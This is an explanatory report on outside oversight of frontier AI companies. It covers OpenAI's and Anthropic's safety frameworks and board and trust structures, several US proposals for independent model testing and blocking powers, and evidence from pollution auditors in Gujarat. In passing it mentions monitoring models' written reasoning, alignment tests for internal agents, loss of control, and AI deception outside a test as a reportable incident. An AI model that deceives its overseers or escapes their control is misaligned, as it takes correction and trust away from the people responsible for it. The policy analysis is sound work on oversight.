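# Outside governance of frontier AI: oversight of company decisions, public alternatives, and the debates on chatbot use and income support

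## Who decides at a frontier AI company, and what outsiders can do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to systems with capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge", so a model can drop out of the category because a better one appears. Two of the leading companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The people who run such a company decide what its models learn to do, how its own staff use them, when to release them to customers and what to tell the public about the risks. Outside governance is the attempt by regulators, courts, independent testers, customers, voters and others outside the company to influence those decisions.

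### One model, from training to withdrawal

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets out fairly explicitly who approves what, so one of the company's models makes a convenient example. The document is a safety framework, a company's published statement of which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and it uses two thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI commits to adequate safeguards during its development as well.

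Until a model comes near Critical, management is largely free to train it as it chooses. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It describes full safety cases, the evidence-based risk arguments used in other dangerous industries, as something to build towards. Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025 was firmer, committing it not to train or deploy models without adequate safety mechanisms. But companies can drop such voluntary pledges, and Anthropic dropped most of this one in February 2026, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Anthropic's chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead.

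AI companies often use their own models in research and operations before releasing them to the public, or without ever releasing them. This is called internal deployment. OpenAI's framework applies to an agent kept inside the company (a model that carries out tasks on its own) only when the agent represents a substantial increase in capability. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, settles doubtful cases. For internal deployment, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists close monitoring and alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Outsiders normally see little of this stage because there is no launch and no customer to notice anything odd.

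Formal testing begins with automated evaluations. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, and the advisory group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not, or needs deeper study. If it has crossed one, a Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could occur, the protections against each route to harm, how well those protections work and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards.

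Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, put the process under some strain. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the judgement, saying that with the right tools the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model got that far, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting the document in mid-August.

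OpenAI invites third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a company's models or examine its practices, if it judges that a deployment warrants it and if suitable testing is available. Even basic facts about OpenAI's internal testing can be hard to establish from outside. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI replied that the team remained, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, could only report both accounts.

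OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether to release a model and accepts whatever risk remains. He or his designee also appoints the members of the advisory group to one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The board may reverse the decision. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

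Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no equivalent rule in Anthropic's prospectus explicitly requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

When something goes wrong after that, the same people mostly decide what to do. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for urgent cases. After a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI tightened its research environments and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Constantin put the extra computing at about 20%. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each risk area and its reasons for deploying. But it may redact or summarise any of this to protect intellectual property or safety, so the public normally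 sees the conclusion and only some of the evidence.

The last decision is whether to withdraw a model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), copies exist "beyond anyone's power to withdraw", as Just Security puts it. Outsiders occasionally intervene, as in June 2026, when the US government put an export control on Anthropic's Fable model after findings by Amazon researchers reached the White House. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and also sells rival models, and the analysts Fortune (2026) consulted disagreed about whether alarm or competition had motivated Amazon.

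### The check that failed in 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed hard. Four days later he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Before this, TIME wrote, questions about the corporate governance of AI had "seemed obscure".

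The board had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive and used it, but it could not uphold the decision against opposition from the employees and investors the company depended on. The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board would stop a dangerous model, because an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to safety concerns. But a board that vetoed a model on safety grounds would face the same pressures, perhaps with more money at stake.

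OpenAI rebuilt this structure in October 2025, turning its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the corporation and, under a memorandum with California's attorney general, can appoint and remove every director. Under the same memorandum, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is much more specific than the "oversight of major model releases" that OpenAI (2025) had attributed to the committee eight months earlier.

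However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to restrain. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thought the settlement was better than earlier proposals but told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some steps to reduce this conflict of interest. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer. But the committee's decisions are not public, as Just Security pointed out, so outsiders cannot tell how strict it is with the company. The agreement may not be permanent either. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure held down the price of a future share sale, he would not be surprised to see the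 company ask for changes to it.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026, is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides control differently. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the securities filing of 26 October, describes the arrangement. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the five classes of stock fit together.

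| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, others | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1% on almost everything else, including the remaining directors | No |
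| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, choose their own successors and elect four of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's filing expressly denies the trust authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who objected to a release would therefore have to work through the directors. The trust does get advance notice of a few actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

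The trust's majority is less firm than its four seats out of seven suggest. One of the four is held by a designated director. If the trust picks that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the matter to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules normally require the committee's members to be independent directors, and Anthropic used an exemption to seat her, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Without the designated seat, the trust has an uncontested choice of only three directors, which is not a majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Anthropic's employees would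 have a formal vote, which OpenAI's employees did not have when they revolted to undo a board decision in 2023.

Vacancies can also affect control of the board. A trust-elected director resigned in May 2026, and in late October the board still had an empty seat. Of the six remaining directors, three had apparently been elected by the trust and three by shareholders. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) worked out from the certificate of incorporation that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties under the company's pre-listing rules. In the same post, loops complained that the trust's founding agreement was not public, so readers could not be sure how shareholders might dissolve the trust.

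In October the trustees were a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, with one place empty. Mowshowitz considers them a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. That seems fair judging by their backgrounds alone, though a company's engineers may well find it harder to win over a generalist than a fellow engineer. Frazier called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped choose the first trustees. The founders' own share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their holding company for 90 days. After that, the trust would be the strongest force in the company.

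### The levers outsiders have

Buying stock gives outsiders little influence. Holders of Anthropic's Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the filing. Outsiders have to use other means, and there are roughly five.

Outsiders can get information through disclosure laws, outside testing or embedded assessments, in which evaluators receive employee-like access. Information alone doesn't stop a decision, but the other measures work badly without it. Outsiders can also block a decision, as the US government did with Fable. Dario Amodei has himself proposed that government should be able to block models that fail independent testing. They can own or build an alternative, such as a publicly funded model, or take a public stake in the existing companies. They can change what customers buy, which requires no legislation but works only if customers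 care and have an alternative. They can also redistribute the gains through taxes, funds or payments, which doesn't make any model safer but changes who bears the financial cost of the companies' decisions. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a US sovereign wealth fund, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described, combines public ownership with redistribution.

Research on chatbot use and proposals for income support both bear on the governance of AI companies. Whether consumers can influence a chatbot's maker depends on what they use it for, how much they rely on it and how readily they would switch, so research on chatbot use helps show how much influence they have. Income support concerns people who may lose their work because of what the companies build, whether or not they are customers. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's essay of June 2026, discusses income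 support alongside its proposal for mandatory testing. It covers wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take lower-paid jobs, and universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, possibly financed by taxes on the relevant companies. One can favour testing without income support, or the reverse, but both respond to the fact that a few firms make choices whose harms fall largely on other people.

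### What kinds of evidence exist

Narayanan and colleagues analyze governance proposals by asking why to govern, what to govern, who should do it and how. The five American proposals they compared agreed on the need for skilled people and sound processes but differed on which techniques work best. Arguments about design can expose a weak assumption, but they can't show that an oversight body would work well. Inspectors and auditors in older industries have a long record that can provide evidence of performance, although the technology is different. Company documents show what a firm was willing to publish. Embedded evaluators see more, but they have to negotiate the terms of their access. Incidents and resignations reveal things that nobody planned to release, which may be untypical for that reason. Laws and public AI projects provide real cases, but most are recent. Polls record opinions,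 which people may not act on, and citizens' deliberation shows what a small group concludes after study. Usage records show what people do with chatbots, and experiments can show some of the effects, usually over short periods. Trials of cash payments measure effects on real households, but a temporary payment to a few people is an imperfect guide to a permanent one in an economy where AI has taken many of the jobs.

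## Proposed outside bodies and the arguments about their design

Between June and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, two members of Congress and an advocacy group published plans for outsiders to do some of the testing of frontier models. The plans differ on who the testers should be, who should pay them and whether anyone should be able to stop a release after a bad result.

### The five plans

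Anthropic's plan borrows from aircraft regulation. Amodei argues that frontier models, like planes, cars and drugs, are valuable products that can kill many people if their makers get them wrong. He would require the models to pass outside tests, as planes have to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The testers would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. A government agency could run the tests, or private organisations could do so under government inspection. The government could block a release that looked too dangerous. Anthropic's framework, published alongside Amodei's essay, adds fines that would be tied to a company's global revenue and increase with repeated violations.

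OpenAI's plan, also from June, would make federal evaluation of a model's capabilities compulsory but let the company decide whether to release the model.

Google modeled its proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, funded by the brokerage industry, that oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. A contributor to Lawfare proposed an AI version in April, Google adopted the structure in June, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, argued for it in a personal essay in July. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* lists his terms. The body would use benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, to decide which models count as frontier. It would write the testing protocols and work with federal agencies and national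 laboratories on national security. Companies would share models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the idea thoughtful, according to Fortune (2026), and David Sacks, a former Trump administration AI adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. By late July the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

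Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would have the Commerce Department license private checkers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and require the largest developers to hire one. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which would start with government examiners and bring in private verifiers later if a sound market for them develops. Under ARI's plan, officials could halt a model immediately but would then have three days to go to court.

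| Plan | What it covers | Who tests | Who pays the tester | Who can block, and on what grounds | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models above 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | A government agency or authorised private evaluators | Developers engage evaluators; government and industry help fund the field | Government, for a significant risk of catastrophe in the four areas | Safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions |
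| OpenAI | Frontier models | Federal evaluators | Presumably the government | Nobody outside the company | No blocking order to appeal |
| Google | Models that reach a benchmark the body chooses | An industry body, with federal agencies and laboratories | The industry | Nobody, while the scheme is voluntary | No blocking order to appeal at first |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Models above 10²⁶ operations; only the largest developers need an IVO | A licensed IVO | The developer | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | A fast hearing, then federal court |
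| ARI | Developers with a model of at least 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in yearly training costs | Government examiners, perhaps later with accredited IVOs | Developers pay IVOs through a fund the regulator runs | Named senior officials, for present or imminent severe harm | Government must go to court within 72 hours |

The operations in the table are the arithmetic steps in a model's training. Their number is a rough and increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. ARI would have the regulator review its threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows officials to raise the thresholds but not to lower them, so a dangerous model from an unusually efficient developer could stay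 outside the law.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, would regulate the company rather than the model. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written shortly before he joined OpenAI, he points out that developers produce many models, that a model's weights may one day change hourly, and that some of the danger comes from how a company uses AI internally. The FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach, since an IVO would examine a developer's governance as well as its tests.

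### Regulatory markets

The idea behind IVOs predates the bill. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They saw problems with both usual options. Legislators and civil servants know too little about AI to write good detailed rules, and can't revise them fast enough. An industry that writes its own rules has obvious reasons to make them lenient.

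Hadfield and Clark proposed dividing regulation between the government and licensed private regulators. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of them but could choose which. The private regulators would work out the detailed rules and tests, and compete for clients by achieving the outcome at lower cost or with better technology. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients fell short.

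Companies that can choose their regulator would prefer a lenient one, and only the threat of losing its licence stops a regulator from being lenient. That threat works well when bad outcomes are frequent enough to count, but less well for catastrophes, because a careless regulator could go years without one and have the same record as a careful regulator.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid this problem by having verifiers judged on their methods too. An applicant for a licence would have to submit its tests, its procedure for ordering corrections and the qualifications of its staff. A licensed verifier could lose its licence if the models it verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That gives an IVO a good reason to record the problems it finds. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for IVOs, argues that competing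 verifiers can keep improving their methods, while a law with fixed rules would fall behind. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likewise praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers and its progress

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July text sorts developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below. Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold would have to publish a report when it deploys the model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A very large developer, with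 more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need an IVO to judge whether the framework's commitments are good enough.

The IVO would see unredacted documents and have access to staff and systems. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the company and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings first. The company would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether they were adequate. Companies could redact the version they publish, but the Under Secretary could review redactions that looked too broad.

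The bill was introduced on 23 July and went to two House committees, where it was still pending in early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). That month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

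Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it still relies on IVOs and lets the government block dangerous models, but contains no binding federal safety standards. As of 4 December, Obernolte was still talking to her but had not formally joined the new version. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill not passed by then has to start again.

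Two competing proposals appeared in the same week. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before any advanced model comes out. An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to test models before they go on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

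### One worrying test under each plan

Suppose a company big enough to meet every threshold trains a model called Heron. On day 0 its staff find that Heron can break into well-defended computer networks without human guidance. The company already uses Heron internally and plans to release it on day 30.

Under Anthropic's plan, an outside evaluator would have to test Heron, and the government could block the launch because cyberattacks are one of the four risks. It would have until day 30 to do so and could try to reverse the release afterwards. The eventual law's definition of deployment would determine whether the government could also stop the company from using Heron internally.

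Under OpenAI's plan, federal evaluators would see the same alarming result but have no power to act on it. Only the company's management or board could stop the launch, though the government might still use another law, as it did with Fable.

Under Google's scheme, the company could hand Heron over on day 0, just in time for a full 30-day review. But while the scheme was voluntary, the company could refuse to hand the model over, or release it regardless of what the reviewers found. A self-regulator might gain more power later. Cato Institute (2026) describes one, under a federal agency, that could investigate weak safeguards, require repairs or recommend that a model lose its certification.

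The FRONTIER Act has more steps. Heron's test result would probably not count as a critical safety incident, which under the July text means something like stolen weights, actual harm, loss of control or deception outside a test. The company would therefore not have to report it within 72 hours, and much would depend on its IVO. If the IVO decided on day 3 that Heron posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary by day 6. On day 7 the Secretary could issue a provisional order against both the release and internal use, which would expire after 45 days, on day 52. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, so one issued on day 52 would run to day 142 and could be renewed only with a new finding. The company could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court.

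If the IVO considered the risk serious but not imminent, Heron would probably come out on time. If its last report had been favourable, the IVO would have to send the company and the Under Secretary a supplementary report by day 10. The company's formal response to the Under Secretary would not be due until day 31, the day after the launch. Officials would have known about the problem for almost three weeks, but the emergency power requires an imminent risk, and the bill defines imminent only as "present or impending".

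ARI's blueprint provides for an earlier halt. Every developer would have to write the conditions for stopping into its own safety framework. If the company and the examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the company should halt until they had settled it. If that failed, a senior official could stop all use of Heron on day 1. The order would lapse on day 4 unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If the government had asked, the order would normally stay in force while the judges considered whether there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

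Under the MONITOR Act, Heron could not be released on day 30 unless officials had approved it, whereas under the Anthropic, FRONTIER and ARI plans, inaction by officials would in effect allow the release. For a short-staffed agency, this difference may matter more than any of the deadlines.

### Finding the experts, and keeping them independent

Ball's main argument for private auditors is that the government can't hire enough good people. In June, he knew of nobody in the administration with frontier AI experience. Senior officials had recently dismissed the new director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models, within days of his arrival. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Private bodies could pay much more, buy computing power quickly and try new methods, such as continuous audits that use AI. Ball also thinks foreign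 governments would trust a private body more than an arm of the US government. He is affiliated with Fathom and also has a tie to OpenAI, so he is hardly neutral, but his description of federal hiring is hard to dispute.

ARI replies that there is no healthy market of IVOs either, so the government has to start the work despite its weaknesses. Special hiring and pay rules, such as those at the national laboratories, could help it recruit. ARI expects the government to run short of capacity rather than competence as the number of developers and models grows, and would bring in private verifiers then. Ball names several existing organisations that might become verifiers, including METR and Apollo Research, which already test frontier models.

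Even with private verifiers, government would need expert officials who can tell a rigorous licence application from a merely impressive one. The July FRONTIER text also depends on a market for verifiers emerging, because developers would never have to hire an IVO if none qualified for a licence. The duty would begin only after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for new clients, and developers would then have up to a year to comply.

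Verifiers may also come to serve the companies they check, a problem called regulatory capture. Google's plan is the most exposed to this because the industry would fund the body that reviewed it, though federal supervision would help. The Council on Foreign Relations commented that choosing the institutional form "was never the hard part", which seems right. FINRA and aviation regulators each have a mixed record on independence, and funding and staffing probably matter more than institutional form.

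Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would choose its own IVO. Few companies are that big, so losing one client could ruin a verifier. The bill would require IVOs to disclose their funding and show their independence from the industry, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on the market every year. ARI proposes going further by passing all fees through a fund run by the regulator, capping the share of an IVO's revenue from any one developer, rotating examiners and restricting moves between verifiers and AI companies. In the proposal's final phase, each developer would have two verifiers, one it chose and one the government assigned, and a marked difference between their findings would prompt a review.

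The two plans disagree most directly over liability. The July bill would protect a licensed IVO from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The one exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them. ARI agrees that limited protection could help a market to start, but would withdraw it once the public depended on the verifiers. ARI's position is stronger, because an IVO that can't be sued for negligence risks only its licence, and the threat of losing it is weak where failures are rare.

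### Standards that don't yet exist

Testers need a standard to test against. Ball complained in June that the administration was in effect licensing models without knowing what it would take to approve one, so "the answer from the government will be 'no'" whenever a company asked for a general release. He would start by having auditors check whether companies follow the safety frameworks they have already written.

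One objection is that each company would then be judged against its own promises, and could pass by promising little. Ball concedes this, but argues that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, that the companies are currently the best placed to try, and that auditors who worked inside several of them would gradually learn which practices should become general rules.

ARI accepts that developers should contribute but would not let them decide. It distinguishes compliance (whether a company follows its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework is good enough), and would never let a private body make the final judgement on adequacy. The government would regularly update its minimum standards and could not allow safety margins to shrink from one update to the next. This could work if research keeps improving the standards, but a mistaken early rule might be hard to remove.

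The July FRONTIER text leaves more to the verifier. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for company frameworks, but an IVO would judge the result by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is very loose. A company could argue that a drug-discovery model would save enough lives to justify a sizeable chance of disaster, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether it would. A flexible standard still has to rule out some risks, even though Fathom and King are right that fixed technical rules would quickly become outdated.

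### The power to block a release

Anthropic used to argue mainly for transparency. Amodei says this was the right policy in 2023 and 2024, because the exact form of the dangers was unclear and early rules might have missed them. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding regulation. He also acknowledges the standard argument against regulation, that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs.

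Many people who accept the need for testing worry more about favouritism. An administration with a blocking power could delay a company that criticised it and approve one that flattered it. OpenAI's plan avoids this by giving officials no such power. But the government intervened without one in June 2026, when it put export controls on Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to selected partners. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew them at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. If the government will intervene anyway, a law with stated grounds, time limits and a role for a judge is better than improvised measures.

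The July FRONTIER text would require the Commerce Secretary to give reasons for any order restricting a frontier model, state what would end the order and send a copy to Congress. Federal officials could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through such an order, although an administration might claim to be acting on different grounds. Much would still depend on one politician, because the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses the verifiers. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before issuing an order but would not need their agreement.

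ARI's procedure is stricter in one important way, because the government would have to take its case to court within 72 hours. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to challenge the order, and it might prefer not to sue if it sells to the government or needs its goodwill for another model. But ARI's approach would require judges to assess a technical danger very quickly, perhaps on evidence that only the developer fully understands.

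### The cost of delay

Developers recoup much of the cost of a frontier model in its first few months on the market, before rivals catch up and prices fall. Ball argues that every week of delay therefore shortens an already brief period of profit. He also worries that investment in data centres, which was planned around customers worldwide, would look reckless if only a hundred approved companies could use the best models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported a similar complaint from an industry critic about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

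How much a review sets a developer back depends on its design. If a model is competitive for six months, a 30-day review that starts only when the model is ready to ship takes up to a sixth of that time. But if every leading developer has to wait 30 days, they lose less ground to one another, and the main beneficiaries are competitors outside the rules, such as foreign companies. Continuous access of the kind that FRONTIER and ARI propose could shorten the wait, because testers would know the model before it was finished. Most of Ball's essay is about a different case, a ban with no published criteria and no end date.

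Ball has another argument that doesn't depend on profits. Developers learn how to make models safe partly by releasing them with tight restrictions and seeing how millions of people use them. A limited release to selected partners would provide some of this experience, but he objects that it would also reserve the most powerful AI for organisations that are already powerful. The case for public release is much weaker when a company publishes the weights, because it can't take them back.

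### Federal and state law

California, New York and Illinois already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Supporters of federal oversight disagree about whether a federal law should override such state rules (pre-emption). Companies would rather deal with one regulator than several, and Ball would like to make the existing state requirements national. The risk is that Congress might replace working state laws with something weaker.

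The bill's sponsors have reduced its pre-emption of state laws with each version. Their June draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July text would have barred new state obligations only on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, had criticised the June draft but welcomed the narrower version in comments published by Capitol Releases. By December, neither Trahan's revised bill nor its two competitors would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

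Anthropic would accept federal pre-emption of state laws only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal, and only on the subjects that law covered. ARI would let a company satisfy a state rule by obeying a federal one that covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well, but states could still demand more. ARI's whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which gives states a reason to keep their own laws.

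## What inspectors and auditors achieved in other industries

Most plans for AI oversight copy an institution from another industry, so the records of those institutions are evidence of how the plans might work. Economists have closely studied private pollution auditors in India and bank supervisors in the United States. The evidence from aviation, accounting, brokerage and social media is mainly case histories, which show how a system failed but not how common such failures are.

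### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large AI developer would choose and pay its own verifier. The Indian state of Gujarat began a similar system for factories in 1996. Plants with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured what came out of the chimneys and drains, and reported to the state regulator. The High Court created the scheme with several safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate.

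These safeguards largely failed. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

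- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements in unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's own. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

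Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants still under the old rules. For particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors tended to invent readings just under the limit, presumably because a very clean result would have looked odd. Across all pollutants, they had falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

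The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for slightly exceeding the limit, but did so in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference in average pollution.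 When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The researchers tested the four changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Higher pay without backchecks would probably have done little, because an auditor could have taken the money and kept inventing readings. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer one auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them.

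The payment rule would be the easiest part to copy for AI. A handful of companies could pay into a common fund, as ARI proposes. Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small group of private AI evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, that often specialise in particular risks. An evaluator would also need months to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work of this kind.

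Backchecks would be the hardest part. Two colleges measuring the same chimney use the same instruments, but two AI evaluators may use different prompts, scoring rules and ideas of what counts as dangerous, so they can disagree in good faith. The company may also have changed the model between the two tests. To tell a careless evaluator from one with a different method, a regulator would need at least a preserved copy of the model and a record of the first test.

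Even leaving backchecks aside, the experiment is evidence against any AI plan that relies mainly on the threat of losing a licence. Gujarat's auditors already faced that threat, along with limits on how long they could keep a client, and these had not kept their reports honest. Honest reports reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them. Under OpenAI's plan, federal evaluators could not stop a release, so an accurate report might change very little.

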